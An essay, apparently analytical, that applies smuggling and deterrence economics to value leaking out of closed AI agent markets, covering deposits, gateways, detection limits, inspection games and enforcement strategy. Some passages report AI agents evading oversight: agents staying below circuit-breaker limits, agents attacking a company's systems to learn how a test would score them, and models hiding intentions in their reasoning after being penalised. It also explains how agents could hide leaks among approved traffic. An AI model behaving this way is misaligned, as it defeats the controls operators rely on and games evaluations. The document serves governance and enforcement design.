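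The deposit has to grow with the value of the credits it covers. If their price doubles, the trader has to add another $18,500 or sell half its holding. An operator that never asks for more than $18,500 has only created a larger fixed penalty. At a gap ratio of 15%, leaking 1,000 credits would then become profitable once a credit cost about $25.10, compared with $16.20 under the original penalty. Even at a price of $10, leaking more than about 4,300 credits at once would be profitable. Several smaller batches would count as one if a single audit would expose them all.

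Some designs for agent markets deliberately cap penalties. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes sorting agents into tiers by how well they keep to their constraints under pressure, and capping the total penalties an agent can face in each tier. The cap would bring back the threshold if the value an agent handled could grow without limit. But the tiers also limit the budget for each kind of action, so an agent has to pass harder tests before it can handle more. Spot audits become more frequent in higher tiers, and an agent that delegates a task is liable for violations by the agent it hires. The audits test an agent's reliability, so an operator worried about leakage would have to add checks on the agent's transactions.

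### Insulation and market rules

*Distributional AGI Safety* combines deposits with several other controls. Tomašev and colleagues wrote it in response to what they call the patchwork AGI hypothesis, the idea that human-level general intelligence may first arise in a network of specialised agents that buy and borrow one another's skills. They propose vetted gateways and human checks to keep such a network away from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure.

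They call the central difficulty "the leakage problem", where "leakage" has a broader meaning than in the smuggling calculation. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but each connection that allows this is also a possible escape route for dangerous capabilities. They think a completely sealed market would be safer but less realistic, so they prefer one in which the operator defines and monitors every input and output. They also warn that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people doing the checks.

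Several of the proposed market rules would change the costs and risks in the smuggling models. Each agent, including those created by other agents, would have a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner, so the operator would know whom to fine. A tamper-proof record of transactions would make leaks easier to detect. Small taxes on transactions between agents would make leaks that needed many transfers more expensive. Automatic "circuit breakers" could raise transaction costs or limit an agent's activity when trading suddenly accelerated, so some of the cost of leaking would rise with volume.

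The closest match to a deposit is a bond that an agent pays into escrow before it may accept high-stakes tasks. The agent loses the bond if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) similarly proposes that an agent that breaks the rules should lose its stake and stop receiving payments. The working paper comes from a foundation that promotes its own digital token, and it describes a design but does not test whether such penalties deter anyone.

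Tomašev and colleagues don't say how large a bond should be. The condition for d suggests an answer for leakage, but their recommendation to keep the details of monitoring secret, so that agents can't game the system, complicates it. An agent would then have to guess the detection probability, and if it guessed 2% when the true figure was 5%, an $18,500 deposit would be far too small to deter it.

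### A legal gateway

The operator can also make leaking less attractive by offering a legal alternative. In Becker's model, people commit fewer offences when they can earn more legally. A gateway that lets traders sell credits outside the market for a fee would have this effect. Some online games run similar official currency exchanges.

In the earlier case, outside buyers pay $13 for a $10 credit, the fixed penalty is $2,000, and a trader who leaks 1,000 credits expects to make $850. If the operator lets anyone export credits for a fee of $2 each, the trader can earn $1,000 on the same batch with no risk and has no reason to leak. By avoiding the gateway, the trader would gain at most the $2 fee on each credit, instead of the $3 price gap.

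Leaking beats legal export only if the fee is higher than

d(v + g) + c + (dS + F)/q.

In this example, a 5% chance of detection means an expected loss of 65 cents on a credit that would sell for $13 outside. Handling adds 50 cents and the fixed items add $1, so the highest safe fee is $2.15. At much higher prices, handling and the fixed items hardly matter, and the highest safe fee falls towards 5% of the outside price. A proportional fine would allow a higher fee.

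Importers can bring gold into India legally by paying import duty. Smuggling fell sharply after India cut the duty in 2024, which suggests that a cheaper legal route can reduce smuggling quickly.

The drawback of a gateway is that it makes the market more permeable. At a fee of $2, anyone can buy a subsidised credit and make $1 by exporting it, so credits intended for research will flow out legally. The operator recovers only $2 of the $3 price gap on each one. It could limit exports with a quota, but traders who missed out would again have the full $3 gap as an incentive to leak credits.

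The operator could instead stop supplying unlimited credits at $10. Traders would then bid the inside price up to about $11, which is the $13 outside price minus the $2 fee. The two prices would then move together, so a jump in the outside price to $20 would raise the inside price to $18. Research agents that had relied on cheap processing time would be exposed to shortages in the human economy. A gateway can therefore end leakage while letting more value cross the boundary than smugglers carried. That may suit an operator whose main concern is rule-breaking, but it would defeat the purpose of a market closed to contain failures among agents.

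### Small traders

Deposits are expensive for honest traders as well as smugglers, because they tie up every trader's money. By contrast, a fine in Becker's analysis costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because other people gain what the offender pays. With a deposit of 1.85 times the value of the credits, a trader with $2,850 could hold only $1,000 of credits, since the other $1,850 would have to stay with the operator. If the operator cut detection to 1% to save on audits, the same trader could hold less than $200 of credits.

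Shavell's work supports this objection. His 1986 paper describes a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage, but is so unlikely to do so that the expected loss is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would shut out firms willing and able to pay for the risk they created. His 2005 paper shows that the best asset requirement in his model is always lower than the possible harm. People with assets just below the possible harm already have nearly the right incentives, so admitting them does little damage and allows some worthwhile activity. Shavell was studying accidents, and leaking is deliberate, but the trade-off is similar. An operator might reasonably set the deposit slightly too low, and accept some leakage, to keep more honest traders in the market.

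A proportional deposit already helps small traders, because one who wants ten credits has to leave only $185. A flat deposit of $18,500 would be much harder on them.

Insurance could help further, if an insurer covered the fine for a modest premium. But Shavell finds that this works well only when the insurer can observe how careful its customers are. Otherwise insurance weakens their incentive to take care, and a plain asset requirement may be better. Suppose a trader leaks 1,000 credits worth $20 each. It expects to lose $1,400 if it has to pay the $37,000 fine itself, but to gain $450 if an insurer pays, not counting the premium it has already paid. An insurer would have to inspect the agent's records and charge more for suspicious trading, or it would pay for the leaks.

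### Small and large breaches

Another worry is that harsh penalties for small breaches leave traders with little reason to avoid large ones. If the operator keeps the whole $18,500 deposit after any leak, a trader's expected loss from the deposit is $925 whether it leaks 10 credits or 1,000. That works out to $92.50 per credit for the small leak and about 93 cents for the large one, so a trader willing to leak at all has an incentive to leak as much as possible. A fine proportional to the size of the leak avoids this, because every extra credit adds the same 93 cents to the expected penalty.

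Proportional fines don't solve the problem when breaches differ in kind. A trader that has already leaked $10,000 of credits stands to lose its entire deposit, so the deposit gives it no further reason not to leak restricted data as well. The worse breach needs a larger penalty, and the trader must have enough money at stake to pay it.

Becker's model implies that more harmful offences should carry both a higher chance of conviction and a heavier punishment. The American figures he collected for 1960 fit that pattern, although he warns that the conviction rates contain large errors. About 58% of known murders led to a conviction, compared with 11% of larcenies. State prisoners served an average of 121 months for murder and 20 months for larceny before their first release.

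In an agent market, the fine for leaking credits therefore shouldn't use up the whole deposit. The operator could require a larger deposit, which would exclude more small traders, or it could catch more leaks. If it caught 10% of batches instead of 5%, the fine on $10,000 of credits could fall to $3,500, which would leave $15,000 of an $18,500 deposit to deter worse violations.

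## The view that smuggling models misdescribe software agents

A larger deposit deters leaking only if whoever decides whether to leak would lose the money. When an AI agent decides, the deposit belongs to someone else. The third view, which Gurney put in general terms, is based on mismatches like this between smuggling models and software agents. Some make leaking more attractive than the smuggling calculation predicts, and others make it less so.

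The calculation rests on five assumptions that software agents may break:

1. Whoever decides to leak bears the penalty.
2. Traders decide independently of one another.
3. A trader who is caught loses the goods.
4. Traders leak because of a price gap.
5. Traders know the costs and the detection probability, and neither changes.

### Who bears the penalty

A human smuggler who loses a cargo is poorer afterwards. An agent market involves the agent, its owner (the person or firm that uses it to trade) and the market operator, and each kind of penalty affects these three parties differently.

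| Penalty | Agent | Owner | Market operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Owns nothing to lose, but may have less money for its task | Pays, if the operator can find it and it has the money | Usually collects the money |
| Suspension | Can't finish its task, though a copy might | Loses legal profits until it launches a replacement | Loses the owner's trading fees |
| Retraining | Later versions behave differently | May get a more cautious or less useful agent | Needs the help of the model's developer, unless it controls the model |

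According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an AI agent "can owe nothing" in law, so the duty has to fall on someone else, such as the firm that deploys it. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter them. Owners could build agents that avoid penalties, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests owners may be reluctant to do so if it means giving up business.

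The break-even gap therefore depends on how the owner rewards the agent. If the owner counts every loss against the agent, the gap stays at $2.11. If the owner counts handling and channel costs but ignores confiscated credits and fines, it falls to about $1.47. If the owner rewards the agent only for the extra money from completed sales, the agent has a reason to leak at any price gap above zero.

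*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compared theories of crime with published records of AI agents breaking rules. It found nothing in the records that matched classical deterrence, in which an offender holds back because it expects a sanction. The consequences fell on developers, their partners and victims rather than on the agents. But the records cover only incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, so they can't show how often a penalty worked.

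*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that agents can respond to penalties. Agents already change their plans when a tool is slow or expensive, so a penalty that hinders an agent's goal should also change its behaviour if the agent knows about it. Researchers have begun to study what makes agents comply with rules, for example in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026).

Even an agent that responds to penalties may escape them. Arbel and his co-authors imagine twins who are both happy as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing one twin deters neither, because the other can carry on. Copies of an agent that share a goal could behave the same way. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) adds that a developer can relaunch a banned agent with slightly different parameters at almost no cost.

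If a suspension costs the owner $5,000 in legal profits, the break-even gap rises from $2.11 to about $2.37. If the owner can launch a replacement within the hour, the suspension adds almost nothing to the gap.

Retraining can prevent a repeat even if the agent never weighed retraining as a penalty, but it can also backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalising models for incriminating reasoning led them to hide their intentions and continue misbehaving. Training of that kind could lower the detection probability, which would also lower the break-even gap.

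### Copies that decide alike

The earlier prediction of a sudden jump in leakage assumed that traders have similar costs. Copies of one model may also reason alike, so they could all leak at once even if their costs differ. Similar reasoning doesn't change any one trader's break-even gap, but it makes total leakage much harder to predict.

Suppose each of ten agents has a 10% chance of leaking 1,000 credits. On average, they will leak 1,000 credits in total, whether or not they decide independently. But the chance that all ten leak is one in ten billion if they decide independently, and one in ten if they always make the same decision.

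Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often small language models made the same mistakes on questions with two possible answers. The correlation between errors, which is zero for unrelated mistakes and one for identical ones, averaged 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. They convert a correlation ρ among N agents into an effective number of independent agents:

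**N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ].**

By this formula, ten copies provide about as much independent information as 1.4 separate forecasters, and ten different models about as much as 2.2. Adding more copies hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.68 the equivalent number of separate forecasters never exceeds about 1.5.

If decisions to leak were as closely correlated as these errors, the standard deviation of total leakage would rise from about 950 credits to about 2,530. Answering questions is very different from deciding whether to break a rule, so the figures are only illustrative. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a related problem in financial markets, where shared model behaviour leaves a part of total trading that can't be diversified away.

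Similar decisions also cause problems for the models in which leakage limits itself. In the earlier example, where each leaked batch narrows the price gap, seven of the ten near-identical traders leak and three hold back, so the copies have to work out which three. If all ten leak, the gap falls from $2.90 to $1.90 and the average trader expects to lose $195.

Language models seem to be bad at this kind of sorting. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as naming a city. When they rewarded pairs for giving the same answer, copies of a model matched 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When they rewarded pairs for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they needed an obscure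 answer, but still chose the same one. The models did better when told to list many answers and pick one at random.

A market may correct some of this herding. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market in which language models choose for shippers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to those choices. The models agreed extremely closely on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which models took part. Copies that all lost money on a leak might make more varied choices next time, if they learned of the loss.

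### Goods that survive confiscation

Confiscation accounts for 53 cents of the $2.11 break-even gap. Confiscation works for compute credits because a trader who loses a credit can no longer use it. But agents will also trade information. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues describe an online agent that sells a robot a summary of where other robots are, so the robot can judge whether a job is fairly priced. The seller still has the information after the sale.

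Suppose traders pay $10 for each copy of a dataset they sell, as they might under a per-copy licence, and the other costs are the same as for credits. If the operator blocks a batch on its way out, the trader still has the data it paid for, so the term dv disappears from the formula. That leaves 50 cents for handling and $1 for the fixed items. Dividing the total by 0.95 gives a break-even gap of about $1.58.

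Higher prices also encourage leaks more when the goods are data, because confiscation doesn't deprive the leaker of copied data. At a gap ratio of 15%, leaking credits became profitable once the price reached about $16.20, but leaking data would become profitable at about $10.50. At a gap ratio of 5%, higher prices didn't help smugglers of credits, but a high enough price makes leaking data profitable at any positive gap ratio. To deter data leaks at any price with a 5% detection rate and a gap ratio of 15%, a proportional fine would have to be at least 2.85 times the value, compared with 1.85 times for credits.

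The trader does even better if it can buy the data once and sell it many times. It could pay $10, make 1,000 copies and break even by selling them outside for about $1.59 each. That is far below the inside price, so the trader doesn't need a higher price outside. The outside price might fall quickly, since every buyer could also make copies, but the data would already have leaked.

Compute credits have the opposite weakness for a smuggler, because the operator could cancel a leaked credit even after someone outside had bought it. If buyers expected the operator to cancel 10% of leaked credits, they would pay at most $11.70 for a credit otherwise worth $13. The price gap would shrink from $3 to $1.70, too little to cover the cost of leaking.

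### Crossing the boundary with nothing to sell

An agent may cross the boundary because it needs something on the other side to finish a task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Prices would not have predicted this attack, since the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how an automated test would score them, according to the evaluation group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

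The calculation can include such cases if the value of finishing the task replaces the price gap. Suppose a research agent needs a file that the gateway blocks, and finishing the task is worth $5,000 to the agent's owner. The agent has a 95% chance of getting the file through. The channel costs $900 and the fixed penalty costs $100 on average, so the owner can expect to gain $3,750. Crossing is worthwhile for any task worth more than about $1,050, even if the file has no price on either side.

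Saving the formula this way makes it harder for the operator to use. The operator can watch prices and estimate when leaking credits will become profitable, but it usually can't see what a task is worth to someone else. If the owner rewards the agent only for finishing, even a trivial task could be reason enough to leak.

Lemieux and Abouzeid explain boundary crossings with a theory the sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1938. When people feel strong pressure to reach a goal and the legitimate route is blocked, some take an illegitimate one if they have access to it. In an agent market, that route would be a leakage channel. On this account, leakage depends on how often the gateway refuses requests that agents need for their work. Lemieux and Abouzeid rate the match between Merton's theory and the AI incidents as only partial, because it's impossible to tell from the records whether the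 agents' reasons resembled human ones.

Proponents of this view suggest giving agents tasks they can finish, or rewarding them for stopping when they can't. In the example, an agent that earned the equivalent of $4,000 for reporting the problem would do better to stop than to cross. A fine could also deter the agent, but only if the agent took it into account.

### Guesses about costs and detection

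A trader acts on its own estimate of the detection probability. An agent that believed the operator caught only 2% of batches would start to leak at a gap of about $1.67, while one that believed the figure was 10% would wait until the gap reached $2.89. Errors in the estimate can therefore raise or lower the threshold.

In a large human market, some of these mistakes might cancel out, but agents may make the same mistakes as one another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. Some of the questions may have appeared in the models' training data, which could affect the result. But if models from three companies tend to be wrong in the same direction, using several models won't reliably protect an operator from a shared underestimate of d.

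Detection can also change in response to what agents do. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit, for example by slowing their transactions to avoid a circuit breaker. They therefore recommend keeping the triggers secret and changing them over time. The operator could then raise d without announcing it, but agents that hadn't noticed would keep leaking until the operator caught them.

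Smuggling costs can also change. An agent might find a cheaper way to disguise records, or a copy might reuse a channel that another agent had already paid for. A new safeguard could raise costs overnight. A break-even gap calculated from last month's costs may be wrong by the time the operator uses it.

### Advantages for the enforcer

Tomašev and colleagues propose tamper-proof records of agents' transactions and main reasons, which overseers could use to trace a harmful outcome back through a chain of agents. Smugglers don't usually keep such complete records for customs. If the records raised the detection probability from 5% to 20%, the break-even gap for compute credits would rise from $2.11 to $4.75. The records would work less well against a sale that the agents arranged and settled outside the market.

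Verifying each agent's owner tells the operator whom to fine. Arbel and colleagues compare such checks with the rules that make banks verify their customers. The operator could also suspend the owner along with the agent, so launching a replacement under a new name wouldn't help. The owner could still try to register through a friend or another company.

The operator's greatest advantage may be its power over copies of an agent. Customs officers who catch one smuggler can't stop everyone who thinks like that person, but an operator that discovers how one agent leaks credits can search every copy for the same pattern, freeze their deposits and revoke the credentials they need to trade. Tomašev and colleagues would also require a reliable way to stop any work an agent had delegated to others. A model's developer can also change the model, which alters the behaviour of every copy that receives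 the update.

The similarity that could make ten agents leak together would also make leaking much riskier for each of them. Suppose ten copies use the same method to leak, and the operator has a 5% chance of catching each one independently. If catching any of them exposes the rest, and the operator can still seize all the credits, the chance that a given copy loses its batch rises from 5% to about 40%. The break-even gap rises to about $10.40.

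A threat to halt every copy has to be believable, though. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even an AI with no concern for people would trade lawfully if credible sanctions made theft less profitable. But people won't impose a sanction that does them more harm than it prevents. If most honest traders use the same model, stopping it would close much of the market. An operator is unlikely to shut down thousands of agents over a few hundred leaked credits, and agents or their owners may realise this.

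### The owner as the smuggler

Defenders of smuggling models can reply that people and firms still own the agents. An owner chooses an agent's instructions, bears the losses from its mistakes and decides how closely to supervise it. The models might correctly describe how the owner weighs profit against penalties, even if the agent never considers a penalty.

Suppose an unsupervised agent would leak ten batches of compute credits a year. At a price gap of $1.50, each batch has an expected loss of $575, so a risk-neutral owner who bears all the costs would pay up to $5,750 a year for controls that prevented the leaks. At a gap of $3, the same leaks bring an expected profit of $8,500, so the owner has a reason to tolerate the leaks even if it never told the agent to leak. The owner's incentive changes at a gap of $2.11, which is also the break-even gap for a trader who carries the credits across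 in person.

The reply works best when the operator can identify the owner, the owner can pay, and supervision costs less than the leaks it prevents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) predicts that fully liable owners will keep tight control over their agents, though this will limit what the agents can do. It recommends starting with owners' liability and moving gradually towards insurance and money the agents themselves have at stake.

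However, supervision can be too expensive. If the controls in the example cost $10,000 a year, the owner would tolerate leaks that lost it money. Arbel and colleagues compare this with a shop worker who commits a violent crime for private reasons. The employer may have had no practical way to foresee or prevent the crime, which is one reason the law also punishes the worker.

There may also be no owner to punish. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an agent that keeps running after its owner dies and another whose owner hides behind shell companies. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes an agent that picks up a harmful strategy from thousands of others on a shared platform, so nobody can trace its behaviour to one person's choices. It argues that the platform's operator could then bear some responsibility for letting the agents interact without moderation.

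Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for when punishing owners isn't enough. People would own the company, but AIs would run it and use its money and computing power to pursue their own goals. A fine would leave the AIs with fewer resources, giving them a reason to follow the rules and to keep out other AIs that might not. If that worked, the smuggling calculation would apply to the company much as it does to a human trader.

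## Whether detection weakens as leakage grows

Most of the calculations so far assume that the operator sets the detection probability, usually at 5%, and that it stays the same however much leaks. Models of smuggling and crime give two reasons to doubt this. Leaks are harder to spot among a lot of approved traffic, and enforcers with limited capacity catch a smaller share of violators when more traders break the rules.

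### Rubber exported at a loss

In the 1950s and early 1960s, rubber usually cost more inside Indonesia than traders could earn by exporting it legally, yet they went on doing so. Pitt (1979), in *A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia*, explains that traders accepted this apparent loss because legal exports helped hide their smuggling. Much of the smuggling went through ordinary customs ports alongside legal cargo, and a firm that bought large amounts of rubber but declared hardly any exports would have attracted attention.

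Pitt describes this with a "smuggling function", which gives the quantity of smuggled goods that gets through based on two inputs: the quantity a firm exports legally and the quantity it sets aside for smuggling. Extra legal exports never reduce the quantity that gets through. Each extra unit set aside for smuggling increases it, but never by more than one unit. Doubling both inputs doubles it. If the firm smuggles more without exporting more legally, it loses a growing share of what it smuggles.

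Suppose rubber sells for $10 abroad and an export tax leaves legal exporters with $6. A firm exports 50 units legally and sets aside another 50 for smuggling, of which 45 get through. It earns $300 on the legal units and $450 on the smuggled ones, an average of $7.50 per unit. Competition among such firms pushes the domestic price up to $7.50. The firm then loses $1.50 on each unit it exports legally and gains an average of $1.50 on each unit it sets aside for smuggling.

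Pitt calls the excess of the domestic price over the legal return "price disparity". In this example it is 25%. For Indonesian rubber it averaged almost 37% from 1955 to 1964, and around the turn of 1962 the domestic price was nearly double the legal return. Bhagwati and Hansen's models can't explain price disparity, because in them legal trade has no effect on the cost of smuggling, so nobody has a reason to export legally at a loss.

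The rubber prices fit Pitt's explanation but don't show how much cover the legal exports provided. Smuggled rubber earned foreign currency that was worth more on the black market, so currency controls could have widened the disparity too. Pitt couldn't estimate the smuggling function, but by assuming it stayed constant over time, he calculated that smugglers took about 262,000 tonnes of rubber out of the country in 1960, or 41% of the total trade.

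Goods smuggled into Indonesia provide similar evidence. Fausti describes a 1974 study by Richard Cooper, which found that goods with tariffs of up to 100% sold for an average of 82% of their full legal cost. For tariffs between 100% and 200%, prices reflected only 39% of the part above 100%, and above 258%, goods with higher tariffs had lower prices. If smuggling had become steadily more expensive as it expanded, prices should have kept rising with the tariff. But the goods with the highest tariffs may have been the easiest to smuggle.

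### More traffic through the gateway

*Smuggling, trade, and price disparity* (Martin and Panagariya, 1984) added the risk of getting caught to this kind of model. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, a firm's chance of detection depends on how much it trades legally, which leads firms to trade legally at a loss. If detection depends only on the total amount smuggled, the loss disappears.

In an agent market, approved traffic through the gateway would play the role of legal trade. Suppose a trader leaks 1,000 compute credits and also sends research results out through the gateway. Its chance of detection is 20% multiplied by the leaked share of everything it sends. With 1,000 approved transfers, half its traffic is leakage, so the chance is 10% and the break-even gap is $2.89. With 3,000 approved transfers, the chance falls to 5% and the gap to $2.11. With 9,000, they fall to 2% and $1.67.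 The additional approved transfers make leaking more attractive, even though the operator's rules haven't changed.

The trader might send approved traffic that loses money, as the rubber exporters did. At a price gap of $3, the fall in detection from 5% to 2% raises the trader's expected profit by $450, from $850 to $1,300. The 6,000 extra transfers are therefore worth making if each one loses less than 7.5 cents. A small fee on every approved transfer would make cover more expensive, though honest traders would pay it too.

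In this example, detection weakens when legitimate traffic grows faster than leakage, which could easily happen in a successful market. If the trader leaks more without sending more approved traffic, the leaked share rises and so does the risk of detection. The operator can avoid this weakening if it can judge each transfer on its own, because the amount of other traffic then matters much less.

Stricter checks can also lead smugglers to put more effort into hiding. Lovely and Nelson (1995) find in *Smuggling and welfare in a Ricardo‐Viner economy* that this extra effort can cancel out the economic benefit of tougher enforcement against smuggling through legal entry points.

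### A limit of fifty catches

Now suppose there is no cover, but the operator's staff can catch only 50 leaking agents a period. If N agents leak and N is at least 50, each has a detection probability of

d = 50/N.

There are 1,000 agents, credits cost $10, the gap ratio is 15%, and the only penalty is confiscation. If we ignore handling and fixed costs, the earlier deterrence condition implies that leaking pays when d is below about 13%. With 50 catches a period, d falls below 13% once more than about 383 agents leak.

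| Agents leaking | Detection probability | Expected profit per credit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | −$10.00 |
| 200 | 25% | −$1.38 |
| 383 | 13% | about zero |
| 500 | 10% | $0.35 |
| 1,000 | 5% | $0.93 |

If 200 agents leak, each can expect to lose money, so some stop. The remaining ones are then more likely to get caught, and eventually nobody leaks. If 500 agents leak, each can expect a profit, so others join until all 1,000 are leaking. Both outcomes are stable, and the tipping point between them is 383 leaking agents. An operator could see no leakage for years and still be at risk, because if more than 383 agents started leaking together, the rest would follow.

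With K catches a period, a gap ratio of r and a fine of f times the goods' value, the formula is

**tipping point = K(1 + r + f)/r.**

Growth in value can lower the tipping point. If the gap ratio doubles to 30%, leaking becomes profitable once about 217 agents do it. Adding agents leaves the tipping point at 383, but that is less than 4% of a market of 10,000. A fine of three times the value raises the tipping point from 383 to about 1,383, which rules out widespread leakage among 1,000 agents but not among 2,000. An operator that relies on proportional fines therefore also has to expand its enforcement capacity as the market grows.

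The tipping point remains when the running example's $2,000 penalty, channel cost and handling are added back. At a price gap of $3, it is about 469 agents.

Copies that make similar decisions could cross the tipping point together. For example, a model update could lead 400 agents to start leaking on the same day. But catching one of them might then expose them all.

### Concentrating enforcement

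Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) study such tipping points in *The dynamics of deterrence*. They show that making punishment more likely can reduce the total amount of punishment, because it can move people from the outcome with many violations to the one with few.

In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009), Kleiman explains the reasoning with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for breaking it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one person a round. If both break the rule, each has a 50% chance of punishment, so breaking it costs each of them $7.50 on average, less than the $10 for obeying. Al moves first and knows that if he breaks the rule, Bob will do better by breaking it too. Both therefore break it, and the authorities punish one of them.

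The authorities could fix this by gaining the capacity to punish both. They could also announce that, if both break the rule, they will punish Al. Al then obeys, which leaves Bob as the only person they might have to punish, so he obeys too and nobody gets punished. Kleiman says the method works in theory for any number of people, as long as nobody wants to be the first to break the rule.

The operator of an agent market could similarly publish the order in which it would investigate leaking agents. The first 50 on the list would be certain to get caught, so they wouldn't leak. The next 50 would then face the same certainty, and so on down the list. But if 50 agents near the top leaked anyway, perhaps because they needed something outside to finish a task, they would use up the operator's capacity to investigate, and everyone below them could leak safely. The list would also have to rank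 owners, or an agent near the top could return under a new name at the bottom.

A more practical version works through the agents in groups. Suppose all 1,000 are leaking and the operator concentrates on 300 of them. Their detection probability rises from 5% to about 17%, so leaking is no longer worthwhile for them. Once they stop, the operator turns to the next 300 and warns the first group that it will return if they start again. Four rounds would cover the whole market. The operator could also hire temporary staff and catch at least 131 agents a period until the leaking stopped, after which 50 a period would be enough to keep it from spreading again.

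Kleiman cites two American programmes, one for people on probation and one against drug dealing, as evidence that this approach can work in practice. His report to the US Justice Department, *When Brute Force Fails*, also recommends warning likely offenders directly. This is in tension with Tomašev and colleagues' advice to keep the details of monitoring secret. An operator could publish its order of priority and keep its methods secret, but agents would still have to believe that the methods worked.

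The operator might also want to hide how many agents were already leaking. *On dynamic deterrence in collective protests* (Jehiel and Leduc, 2026) studies a government deciding when to crack down on a growing protest. Once enough people have joined, punishment no longer deters others, because there is safety in numbers. If people can't see the protest's exact size, the government may delay its crackdown to keep them uncertain, and the protest can grow past the point where punishment would have worked. An operator that delayed enforcement to avoid revealing the scale of leakage could likewise let it grow until punishment no longer worked.

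### When the operator chooses whether to inspect

Detection can weaken because capacity is limited, or because the operator decides that looking for leaks isn't worthwhile. The usual model of this choice is the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes it as a contest between citizens who may commit a crime and inspectors who may check on them. A citizen gains from a crime if nobody inspects and loses if someone does. Each inspection lowers the inspector's payoff, and finding a crime raises it.

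Suppose a trader can leak 1,000 credits at a price gap of $1.50 per credit. The trader gains $1,500 if the operator doesn't audit the batch and loses $10,000 if the operator does. An audit costs the operator $200 and always detects a leak if there is one. Each leak caught is worth $2,000 to the operator.

Audits cost more than they bring in if fewer than 10% of batches are leaks, so the operator audits less below that rate and more above it. Traders leak only if the chance of an audit is below 13%. The only equilibrium is for traders to leak 10% of the time and for the operator to audit 13% of batches.

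Adding a fine of three times the credits' value raises the trader's potential loss to $40,000, so an audit rate of about 3.6% is enough to deter it. The higher penalty therefore reduces inspection, but traders still leak 10% of the time because the operator's costs and rewards are the same as before.

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this game to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, the mistake of treating an opponent's behaviour as a fixed probability. The smuggling calculation makes the same simplification by treating d as fixed. Fausti criticises Pitt's model for treating enforcers as passive, and says that the firms in Martin and Panagariya's model in effect set their own chance of detection.

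The result changes if the operator keeps the fines. A $30,000 fine would make catching a leak worth $32,000, so audits would pay for themselves even if only about 0.6% of batches were leaks, and leakage would settle at that level. Higher fines would then reduce leakage by paying for more enforcement, but they would also give the operator a reason to accuse honest traders. The operator could instead commit in advance to auditing, say, 15% of batches and let outsiders verify that it does, so that traders would no longer expect fewer audits when leaks became rare.

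Other inspection models also find that penalties matter. *Understanding the Interaction between Cyclists' Traffic Violations and Enforcement Strategies* simulates cyclists and traffic police under three levels of fixed penalty. The violation rate fluctuates around 38% at the lowest penalty, 30% at the middle one and 25% at the highest, while the enforcement rate falls from about 83% to 50%. The basic game predicts only the fall in enforcement.

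Indonesian coffee shows what can happen when enforcers have little to gain. Its price disparity averaged 40–45% in 1960 and 1961. In 1962 the country joined an international agreement that limited its coffee exports, and the disparity jumped to more than 200%. Small farmers received little of the quota, so they had a strong reason to smuggle. Pitt suggests that the government also had less reason to stop them, since coffee above the quota couldn't be legally exported and taxed.

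Customs officials might collect more tax by allowing some smuggling. In Pitt's model, smuggling raises the domestic price, which encourages production, so legal exports can increase along with illegal ones. An operator that earned a fee on every approved transfer could have a similar reason to be lenient.

### Chance in a small population

Ishikawa and Fontanari model the inspection game with people who copy one another instead of calculating an equilibrium. Citizens and inspectors compare their results with those of a randomly chosen peer and sometimes switch to the more successful strategy. In a very large population, crime and inspection then rise and fall in endless cycles. The average crime rate over a cycle equals the equilibrium rate, so the size of the penalty still doesn't affect it.

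In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates either crime or obedience. The researchers ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very high. Surprisingly, it also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime. Crime was most likely to take over when the penalty was between these two levels.

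Under a high penalty, the cycles bring crime so close to zero that a small chance fluctuation can eliminate it. If the penalty is light, inspection tends to become universal first, and then crime disappears. But in the large-population version, high penalties also make the peaks more extreme, with nearly everyone committing crimes at the worst point of the cycle.

These results rely heavily on imitation. If no citizen commits crimes, no criminal is left to copy, so crime can never return. In an agent market, it could return as soon as an owner launched a new agent with different instructions. The effect of high penalties also depends on how the model sets the speed of learning. The chance of switching strategies is the difference in payoffs divided by the largest possible difference, so a huge penalty makes inspectors very slow to change. Without that assumption, high penalties might not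 work as well.

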